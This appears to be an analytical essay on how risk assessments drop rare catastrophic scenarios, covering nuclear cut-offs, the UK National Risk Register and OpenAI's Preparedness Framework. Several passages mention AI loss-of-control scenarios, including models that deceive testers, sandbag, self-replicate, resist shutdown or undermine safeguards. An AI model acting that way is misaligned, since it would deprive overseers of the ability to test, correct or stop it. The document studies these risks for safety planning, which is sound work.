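Suppose floods contribute 3 in a million per year at some plant. That exceeds the cut-off, so the assessor has to study them. But if the assessor first divides floods into four ranges of height that contribute 0.75 in a million each, every range falls below the cut-off and can be removed, even though the plant is as likely to flood as before.

Dividing a hazard by severity is often good practice, because a small flood and a large one affect a plant differently. But comparing each part with a cut-off meant for the whole hazard is a mistake. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Nuclear Energy Agency summarises, prevents this by requiring an estimate over the hazard's full range of severity.

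*Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the reactor maker Westinghouse, looks at new reactor designs whose core damage frequency from internal faults is already around 1 in a million per year. The NRC expects assessors to adjust the cut-off to a plant's own level of risk, which for these designs means a cut-off of about 1 in 100 million.

Fiely and colleagues sorted meteorites into 17 size ranges. For each range they estimated how often one hits the Earth, then multiplied that rate by the share of the Earth's surface on which an impact would send winds of 100 miles per hour across the plant. They report a total of 6.15 in 100 million per year, though the 17 figures in their table add up to about 6.6. Both totals exceed the cut-off, so meteorites need more study.

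An assessor who tested the 17 ranges separately would drop 16 of them for falling below the cut-off and keep only meteorites between 25 and 50 metres across. The 16 dropped ranges have a combined likelihood of 3.5 in 100 million, three and a half times the cut-off. Splitting the remaining range into four equal parts would remove it as well. Fiely and colleagues instead added the ranges together, which is why meteorites exceeded the cut-off in their test.

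Their treatment of the largest meteorites is more doubtful. Objects over 1.5 kilometres across, the most destructive event on the list, have about a 71 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year. Fiely and colleagues counted only impacts within 1,350 kilometres of the plant, which divided the figure by 89, to 0.8 in 100 million, and brought it under the cut-off. They acknowledge that this may be optimistic, since an impact of that size would affect the whole planet.

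### The case against stricter cut-offs

The Westinghouse engineers had a similar problem with solar flares. A flare can disturb the power grid and cut off a plant's outside supply. Storms stronger than the one of March 1989 occur about once in 51 years, and a modern plant that loses outside power has roughly a 1-in-a-million chance of core damage, or less. Such storms therefore add up to about 2 in 100 million to the yearly chance of core damage, which is at or above the cut-off.

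For flares larger than any on record, the engineers had 400 years of sunspot observations and no events. Dividing zero by 400 would give a frequency of zero, so they followed a statistical convention and counted half an event:

0.5 / 400 = 0.00125 per year, or once in 800 years

Multiplied by the same 1-in-a-million chance of core damage, this adds 0.125 in 100 million per year.

The half-event convention is better than writing zero, but it can't supply information the record lacks. If such flares occurred six times as often as estimated, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 400 years. A far lower frequency would fit the record even better. The chance that a flare leads to core damage matters just as much as the flare frequency. A flare this large could also damage the plant's instruments and controls, and if that raised the chance of core damage to 1 in 100,000, the scenario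 would exceed the cut-off even with the flare frequency unchanged.

Golovchuk and Van Opstal faced the same difficulty in Belgium. They took a frequency of once in 150 years for an extreme solar storm, then multiplied it by 0.1 for the chance that the storm would severely affect Belgian plants. They chose the 0.1 by engineering judgement and said someone could refine it later. The result was close to their cut-off for core damage, so a different choice of that factor could have reversed the decision. They also said their cut-offs are "not intended to be sharp lines", which is sensible given such inputs but leaves a lot of room for discretion.

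Fiely and colleagues conclude that the stricter cut-off takes a great deal of effort and adds little safety. Engineers can quickly drop meteorites from an older plant's assessment, but for a safer plant facing the same meteorites they need a detailed study. That study takes time they could spend on fire. In Westinghouse's own AP1000 design, fire and earthquakes account for 73% of a total core damage frequency of 2.2 in a million per year.

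This is a fair point about priorities, although the paper gives no figures for engineering time and Westinghouse has an interest in the answer. There is also a good reason for the adjustment, because at the AP1000 a hazard just under the old cut-off of 1 in a million would equal 45% of the plant's entire calculated risk. Dropping several such hazards would make the total nearly meaningless.

One of the engineers' three options is to set the cut-off at 1% of the risk from all hazards rather than from internal faults alone. For the AP1000, that would be 2 in 100 million per year. Their meteorite total is three times that, so the change wouldn't solve the problem they describe. A plant with a higher fire risk would also get a more lenient cut-off for every other hazard.

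Another option is to stop refining frequency estimates for events that would destroy a plant of any design. The engineers point out that such an event would probably kill more people nearby than the reactor accident it caused. That may well be true of a direct meteorite strike. But before taking this option, assessors would have to establish that no change in design or location could help, which often requires analysis.

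The last option is to drop events that would devastate a continent or the planet, such as the impact of a meteorite over 1.5 kilometres across. This is reasonable for a reactor, because the reactor doesn't make an impact more likely and would add little to the damage. Governments also pay other people to study asteroids. The reasoning fails when the thing under assessment could cause the catastrophe. If an AI system could devastate the planet, the scale of the damage is a reason for its developer to keep that scenario in the assessment.

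The Nuclear Energy Agency raises a related idea, an "absolute threshold". Nuclear risk assessments leave out wars and pandemics, although history suggests that these recur every few decades or centuries. If those omissions were mistakes, leaving out much rarer events too would add more mistakes, though one could argue that assessors should do so to be consistent and avoid biased results.

### When the calculation may be wrong

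So far the cut-offs have been compared with estimates as if the reasoning behind each estimate were sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this is a serious error. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is correct. The actual probability has to include the chance that it isn't:

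P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the argument is sound (A), and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If both figures are read as annual frequencies, the report's figure would be below the American nuclear cut-off by a factor of 1,000, while the corrected figure would be slightly above it. For a catastrophe that killed eight billion people, the correction would raise the expected loss from 8 deaths to about 8,000.

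The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Their main example is a 1999 study of whether a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. The study put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

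The study did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions have never destroyed the Earth or other visible bodies. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed the alternative, because observers exist only where their planet has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety study doesn't necessarily mean there is a danger.

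An estimate of one in a billion is so close to zero that allowing for error nearly always raises it. With a risk of 10%, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even with a 90% chance that it is and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate would be about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

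The formula depends on P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which nobody can measure. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be only 2 in a billion. The formula therefore can't show that a catastrophe is likely. It does show that one calculation can't establish a probability much smaller than the chance that its argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small makes no practical difference to the total.

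This creates a problem for any cut-off that becomes stricter as the harm grows. American guidelines for dams, which the Nuclear Energy Agency describes, suggest that the case for reducing a risk weakens below 0.001 expected deaths per year. That is a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that would kill 100 people, and 1 in a billion for one that would kill a million. A single argument can rarely support a frequency as low as 1 in a billion.

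If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, which would bring the total in the example above down to about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise the Large Hadron Collider analysis for this structure. Its arguments are that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. But the benefit disappears if the arguments share a mistaken assumption.

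### Probability estimates for AI

Nuclear assessors compare hazards by their contribution to a single outcome, core damage, so a fixed cut-off applies to roughly similar harms. AI scenarios range from a few deaths to billions, so the same cut-off would apply to very different harms. Nuclear assessors can also break a plant into pumps, valves and generators with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network does not divide into parts in this way, and that a capable system might fail in ways its designers never considered.

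The historical record is little help in setting a minimum. The half-event convention counts zero observed events as half an event, so four years of widespread use without a given catastrophe would produce an estimate of 0.5 / 4, or 12.5% per year. That figure is high because the record is short, and it provides almost no information about the risk.

Researchers have tried two main ways to handle the missing data. Wisakanto and colleagues replace exact probabilities with bands that each cover about a factor of ten. Assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, trace how each could lead to harm, and write down the assumptions behind every estimate. The bands suit the quality of the evidence, but when one straddles a cut-off, assessors can't use it to decide whether to drop the scenario.

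*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating risk numerically, which SaferAI developed mainly on cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. If 100 attackers make two attempts each, with a 1% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, the expected loss is $2 million a year. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. If the model doubled both the attempts and the chance of success, the expected loss would rise to $8 million a year.

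To check the process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks for comparison. For unprecedented scenarios, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from expert estimates and revising them as test results arrive. It also warns that experts may overestimate widely discussed dangers.

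Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios, then screened them, partly by how common they had been in the past and how realistic they seemed. They deliberately kept some novel elements, but a preference for historical precedent will tend to count against tail scenarios. Dividing the risk among so many scenarios can also lead to the splitting error. A total risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, spread evenly over 560 scenarios, is less than 2 in a million per year for each.

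Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make a scenario look much rarer than it is. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If the same AI skill determines all five, so that an attacker who can do one can do them all, the attack succeeds once in ten. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together.

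Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that many current methods may produce only lower bounds, because each covers a fraction of the possible scenarios. They also see no way yet to check the results against outcomes, since the catastrophes haven't happened. A lower bound above the cut-off shows that a risk deserves study, but one below the cut-off doesn't justify dropping the risk.

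*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. It is answering the objection, sometimes used to dismiss AI catastrophes, that a large enough claimed harm could make any absurd possibility seem worth studying. For example, the seventeen sceptics of Scenario A put it at 0.01% over five years, or 2 in 100,000 per year, which is 20 times the American nuclear cut-off. A nuclear assessor would have to keep the scenario even without the panel's three supporters. An AI developer with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 per year would drop it. The developer would also drop any other scenario that could kill a million people and had an expected loss of just under 1,000 deaths a year.

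## Writing the risk register: worst cases, time limits and salience

Even if a danger passes the likelihood cut-off, its entry in the risk register can still omit a tail scenario while the category stays on the list. The UK's National Risk Register is a useful example because the government publishes both the entries and the method behind them.

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

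### How officials score a risk

Officials give every risk two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario in the entry happens at least once within two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, which can change quickly, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, disruption of essential services and economic damage. The likelihood bands below come from the 2026 guide, and the impact bands are examples from *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (UK government, 2025).

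| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each likelihood band covers risks roughly five times as likely as the band before it, and each impact band covers risks five to ten times as harmful, so officials can put very different risks on one chart. But the top impact band has no upper limit, so a nuclear accident that killed 1,500 people and a pandemic that killed a million would both score 5 for deaths.

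### The reasonable worst case

Both scores describe a single version of the risk, which the government calls the reasonable worst case. Officials exclude the highly unlikely versions and describe the worst of the rest. In the 2026 scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. The scenario's likelihood is given as 5–25%. According to the guide, the real share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower.

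Suppose a danger could unfold in three ways over five years: a 10% chance of 500 deaths, a 1% chance of 20,000 deaths and a 0.05% chance of five million deaths. The expected losses are 50, 200 and 2,500 deaths. If officials discount the third version as highly unlikely and write up only the second, the register leaves out the version that accounts for 91% of the expected loss. Someone checking the register for gaps would probably miss this, because the danger has an entry.

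Unlike the nuclear guidance, the 2025 register gives no probability below which a version of a risk counts as highly unlikely. Officials write extra scenarios when a different version would have substantially different impacts or need different planning. For example, they score national and regional power failures separately. The same rule could keep a rare catastrophic scenario in the register, but only if officials applied it before discounting the unlikely versions.

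Even the impact score for the chosen version can be badly wrong. The 2025 register gave a failure of water infrastructure the lowest impact score, 1. In 2026 the UK government raised it to 5, because further analysis found much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. Officials could correct the score because the risk was still on the register.

To avoid revealing too much about individual threats, the government also groups some sensitive risks in the public register, such as conventional attacks on different kinds of infrastructure, and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. If two attacks in a group had an impact of 3 and a third had an impact of 5, the group would appear at about 3.7, and readers would not know that it contained a catastrophe.

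### Planning for influenza before COVID-19

The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and up to 750,000 people died. In the other, several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. COVID-19, an emerging infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021), a parliamentary committee report, contrasts the death toll with the projected 100.

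The government had foreseen a pandemic on this scale but had planned for a different pathogen. In its 2011 influenza strategy, it assumed the country could not stop a new virus from spreading, and planners concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. They stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against influenza but not coronaviruses, and did much less to prepare for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns.

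In February 2016, health officials had rehearsed a closer match in Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for exposed people, but the main pandemic plan remained the one for influenza.

The UK government has since explained that officials expected an influenza plan to overlap considerably with a plan for other respiratory diseases, because any new pathogen that spreads through the air is likely to resemble influenza in some ways. The assumption was partly sensible, since both kinds of pandemic fill hospitals and keep staff at home, but the plans overlapped much less on measures to stop the spread.

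The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its July 2024 report on preparedness that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the reliance on a single reasonable worst case and found that planners had focused on dealing with the effects of an outbreak and paid too little attention to preventing or limiting one. Hallett recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each risk.

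### Time limits and chronic risks

Assessing malicious risks over two years and other risks over five makes malicious risks look less likely by comparison when both appear on the same chart. An attack with a 4% chance of happening in two years has about a 9.7% chance in five, if the yearly chance stays constant. Officials would give the attack a likelihood score of 3 and a flood with the same yearly chance a score of 4.

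Time limits matter more when a danger is growing. Suppose no AI system could cause a certain catastrophe for the next three years, and the chance is 1% a year after that. The chance is then zero over two years, about 2% over five and about 16% over twenty. An official using the two-year period would have no reason to add the catastrophe to the register. By the time the risk was large enough to score, there might be little time left to prepare.

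The government handles many long-term dangers separately, as "chronic" risks. An acute risk is a distinct event that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk, such as climate change, does damage continuously, usually over a longer time. *Risk assessment methodology* (Cabinet Office), which officially describes the method behind the 2023 edition, explains that governments usually address chronic risks through policy changes rather than emergency measures. The register last included them in 2020. In October 2025, *Climate Change* (UK government), a written answer to Parliament about climate tipping points, described the register as covering acute risks likely within two to five years.

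The UK government first published a separate report on chronic risks, *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It lists 26 risks but does not score their likelihood or impact, because the government considers such assessments less effective for lasting, system-wide problems. Officials instead reviewed research, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

Under the document's instructions, organisations running their own workshops brainstorm without rejecting any idea as too improbable, then keep the most challenging scenario and discard the least challenging. This approach is nearly the opposite of planning for a reasonable worst case. But without scores, nobody can compare a chronic risk with an acute one or see how much attention each deserves.

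One of the 26 risks, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no chapter. Readers know that it is missing and why, because there is a note that the analysis is under review.

### Where AI appears

The 2025 register's list of acute risks has no entry for AI. None of the seven risks added in 2026 concerns an AI system acting outside human control. According to the guide, AI's evolving impact is a chronic risk, and the government monitors how AI affects other entries, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

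The AI chapter of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Under long-term uncertainties, it discusses employment and a possible AI arms race between countries. Its definition of the risk mentions that AI is advancing faster than safety measures, but it doesn't describe a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system.

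The chapter does connect AI to one catastrophe, noting that advanced models might help someone design a biological weapon. The register has entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the largest of these has an impact score of 5. Departments must now show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so the process can cover an AI-assisted attack. But such an attack shares an entry with attacks that don't involve AI, and readers can't tell how much AI adds to the likelihood.

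The public register omits loss of control, even though parliamentarians have raised it with the government. In a January 2026 debate (Hansard, 2026), Lord Fairfax cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. The following month, an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office, 2026). In its own answer the next month, the department said that many experts take the possibility seriously (*Artificial Intelligence*, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026).

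The government has therefore not dismissed the scenario. But Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for it, so a hospital or local council using the public register cannot compare it with a pandemic or a power failure. The scenario also fits the chronic category badly. AI could gradually take over decisions from people, which would be a chronic risk. But a system that suddenly disabled networks and resisted shutdown would need an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk.

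### Which risks come to mind

Assessors can score only the scenarios that someone proposes, so salience, or how readily a scenario comes to mind, filters the list before any written rule applies. In a 1978 study by the American psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants estimated how many deaths various causes produce. Participants judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, though diseases killed about 15 times as many. Accidents are easier to remember because they are dramatic and often in the news.

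Recent events influenced the 2026 register. The new entry for "digital resilience failure" draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, which involved the security company CrowdStrike (Defence Online, 2026). Reported cyberattacks on water companies led to a new entry on water infrastructure, and officials used lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to revise the entry on power failure. Learning from disasters is a large part of a register's purpose, but it can't help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

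Familiar categories have a similar effect. The 2025 register listed eight kinds of cyberattack by target, including gas, electricity, transport and a retail bank. An official who thinks of a ninth target can easily place it and copy a previous entry. Someone who wants to add an AI system that deceives its operators first has to argue about whether it is a cyberattack, an accident or something else. It is even unclear whether to use the two-year or the five-year period, because the method for malicious risks assesses attackers' intent, and a person may not have intended the harm.

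Government departments own the risks and assess their likelihood and impact. Their staff know the subject, but a department has less reason to study effects outside its responsibilities, and a scenario that crosses several departments may have no clear owner. Because of this problem, the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, take over from individual departments in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole system.

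In three experiments published in 2025, with 769 participants in total, Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar tested when people notice racial bias in an AI system. They showed participants examples of the photographs used to train a system that recognises facial expressions. In one version, most of the happy faces were white and most of the sad faces were Black. Most participants noticed no bias in the photographs. Black participants were more likely to notice it, especially when the data linked Black faces with sadness. People generally became more suspicious when the system visibly performed worse for one race.

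The result suggests that people are likely to overlook an AI fault until it produces a visible failure, particularly if it doesn't affect them. But a hidden fault in training data is very different from a catastrophe, and the participants were members of the public rather than risk assessors.

In a larger study, also published in 2025, political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test how news coverage affects people's concerns about AI. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, so drawing attention to a rare catastrophic scenario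 need not distract people from more immediate risks.

Salience can sway experts too, which may help explain why the expert panel's top concerns in Saeri and colleagues' study only partly matched the panel's own severity ratings.

### Faults of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The UK government and many companies use one to compare their risks. The grid is easy to read, but risks in the same cell look equally serious.

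Here are two invented risks beside scenario A, the AI scenario from the earlier panel, using the panel's average probability:

| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 0.5% | 1,200 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Scenario A | 0.76% | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5 | 7,585 |
| Flood | 20% | 1,200 | 4 | 5 | 240 |

The leak and scenario A fall in the same cell, although A's expected loss is more than 1,200 times as large. The flood ranks above both because it has the same impact score and a higher likelihood score, yet its expected loss is about a thirtieth of A's. If officials used the panel's median of 0.01% instead of its average, A would move to the lowest likelihood band, which covers every probability below 1 in 500, including one in a billion.

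These errors come from the broad bands, especially the missing upper limit on impact. A sixth impact score for more than 100,000 deaths would separate A from the other two. The 2026 register has a real tie of this kind. A pandemic and a failure of water infrastructure both score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. They may deserve equal attention, but readers can't tell that from the matrix.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe hazards, such as tail scenarios, tend to be rare and mild ones common.

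The UK government reduces the problem a little by giving each score a confidence rating and drawing lines on the chart to show uncertainty. An assessor could do more by printing the estimated probability and death toll beside each cell, so that readers could see which tied scores are misleading.

### What reviewers recommended and what changed

The House of Lords committee had access to a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment and took evidence from 85 witnesses. It concluded that the assessment process was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and failed to account for long-term dangers or disasters that trigger one another. Scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence about which risks deserved priority. The committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasting separate disasters and more on general resilience, the ability to withstand and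 recover from many kinds of shock.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government in 2021, reached similar conclusions. It recommended developing several scenarios for each risk to explore the uncertainty. It also recommended basing priorities more on a risk's impact and the country's preparedness, and less on likelihood. This would raise the priority of tail scenarios considerably, because they score lowest on likelihood.

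The government has adopted part of this advice. It lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, and it now updates risks as evidence arrives instead of waiting for a full reassessment. The pandemic entry no longer assumes influenza. *Health Security Risk Assessment* (UKHSA, 2025), the first such report from the UK Health Security Agency, sets out separate reasonable worst cases for a range of health risks. In *National Security* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a written answer from March, Jarvis said policy makers are encouraged to look for linked and compound risks at every update.

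However, the 2026 guide still excludes highly unlikely extremes when it defines the reasonable worst case, and it still ranks the most significant risks by likelihood and impact. Another parliamentary committee reported in November 2026 that most plans still deal with one emergency at a time and would not cope with several at once (*Are we ready?*, House of Lords, 2026).

### The case for leaving out extremes

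The government excludes extreme scenarios to keep planning proportionate. A local council has a limited budget, and if every entry described the worst disaster anyone could imagine, the council would learn little about how many beds, pumps or generators to buy. Extreme scenarios also tend to look alike, since most end with every service overwhelmed. A severe but plausible flood is a more useful scenario for a council preparing for next winter's floods.

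The Cabinet Office adds that the assessment is meant to cover a representative selection of risks, not every risk. Planners use the selection to prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of essential services. A hospital needs backup power whether a storm, a cyberattack or a malfunctioning AI system cuts off the supply. On this view, leaving out a scenario does little harm if its consequences appear elsewhere in the register.

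The argument is strongest for emergencies that are similar in scale to those on the list and leave institutions able to respond. It is weaker when the omitted version is much larger. Backup generators that last three days don't help much in a three-month blackout, and a catastrophe that destroyed the emergency services would leave nobody to carry out the plan.

Preparing for shared consequences also does little to prevent the harm. As the influenza plans showed, measures that prevent harm from one cause may be useless against another. An AI developer can withhold a model, change it or restrict who uses it before anyone is hurt, but it needs to know how the harm would come about to choose among these measures. If it used the government's method for its own risk register, it could drop the scenarios it is best placed to prevent.

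## Deciding which dangers an AI developer will track

Most large AI developers use relevance criteria to choose which dangers their safety frameworks will cover. A danger that fails one criterion may get no tests, no safeguards and no further mention, however large the possible harm. OpenAI is the most useful case because it published its criteria, explained why several dangers failed them, and had a serious incident fifteen months later that tested its list.

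### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy introduced in December 2023. OpenAI promises to measure capabilities in certain areas, which it calls Tracked Categories, before each major release and to prepare safeguards for when a model reaches a set level. A danger must meet all five of the following criteria to become a Tracked Category.

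| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Kind of scenario it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can anyone identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm? | A danger whose steps nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Can OpenAI build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm? | A danger with no good test, such as a model that hides its abilities |
| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars? | Damage to rights or institutions that shows up in neither figure |
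| Net new | Was the outcome out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost? | An old danger that AI makes more frequent |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Would people feel the harm at once, or be unable to repair it? | Slow harm that looks repairable at every stage |

The plausibility criterion is fairly lenient toward tail scenarios. OpenAI asks for a pathway, but does not require most experts to believe in it or its probability to exceed a minimum. In the earlier example of a twenty-member panel, scenario A could pass because it had a stated pathway, even though only three members supported it. Scenario C, a hunch with no pathway, would fail, and probably should.

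Measurability is a different kind of condition because it depends on the state of testing, not the size of the danger. A scenario that could kill a million people has the same expected loss whether or not anyone has written a test for it. OpenAI has a practical reason for the criterion, since it cannot tie safeguards to a capability level that nobody can detect. But some of the gravest scenarios involve a model that deceives its testers, and those are among the hardest to measure.

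Whether a danger counts as net new depends on how the assessor describes it. Suppose state laboratories have a 0.1% chance per year of causing an outbreak that kills a million people, and AI raises that to 0.2% without changing who could cause one, what it would cost or how many people it would kill. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, but a strict assessor would exclude the danger because such an outbreak was already possible. Biological terrorism qualifies as net new because a model could help novices, who count as a new kind of attacker.

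The fixed date in this criterion helps assessors notice dangers that grow gradually. If the number of people able to carry out some attack doubled every year from a base of 100, it would reach 3,200 after five years, and an assessor comparing with the first year would see a 32-fold increase. An assessor who compared each model with the previous year's tools would see only a doubling each time, and might never find anything new enough to track.

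The last criterion requires forecasting how well society could repair the damage. A slow harm can still meet it if the damage can't feasibly be repaired, but people rarely agree on that in advance. The UK government could leave a gradual AI danger unscored because it is chronic, and OpenAI could leave the same danger untracked because it seems repairable.

### How often five criteria drop a real danger

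Consider a danger that truly meets all five criteria. If assessors correctly recognise this 90% of the time for each one, and their errors are independent, the chance that they keep the danger is

P(keep) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

They would drop the other 41% of such dangers, even though each judgement is right nine times in ten. To cut the loss to 10%, they would have to be right about 98% of the time on every criterion.

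The 90% is an illustration, and the errors probably aren't independent. An assessor who doesn't understand a pathway is likely to misjudge both its plausibility and whether anyone could measure it. If all five errors always occurred together, the loss would be 10%. The actual loss would usually be between 10% and the loss if the errors were independent.

Requiring any four of the five would cut the loss from 41% to about 8%, but it would also let in many more dangers that fail a criterion. With the same 10% error rate, assessors would admit about 69% of the dangers that fail exactly one criterion, compared with about 7% if all five were required. Admitting these dangers wastes effort if they have no pathway, but may be the right decision if they only lack a test so far.

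The 41% also covers only mistakes in applying the criteria. If an assessor correctly finds that a danger can't be measured, the rule excludes that danger even though the assessor made no mistake.

### What OpenAI moved, and why

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The 2025 version has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level opens up a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

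OpenAI also created a lower tier, the Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
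- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

In these areas, OpenAI promises to develop its account of how harm could arise, work on better tests and share summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. These areas have no capability level that triggers a set response, as the High and Critical levels do in other areas.

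In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It argued mainly that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and that persuasion risks don't fit the framework's criteria and its definition of severe harm. Its tests had found some risk, since in 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, the same as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and higher than for cybersecurity. The announcement lists the measures that remain: rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

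The need for solutions in society gives other people a reason to act too, but it doesn't affect how much harm persuasion could do. The severity argument is stronger for ordinary influence campaigns, which seldom kill thousands of people. But OpenAI removed the whole persuasion category, including scenarios where a model manipulates officials during a military crisis. Such a scenario could meet the severity criterion even if nearly every other persuasion scenario fails it.

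OpenAI explained the nuclear decision in more detail, saying that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The physical obstacles are a reason to think the scenario unlikely, but the secrecy only makes it hard to study. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A reader can't tell which reason was decisive. OpenAI's models still refuse high-risk requests about building weapons.

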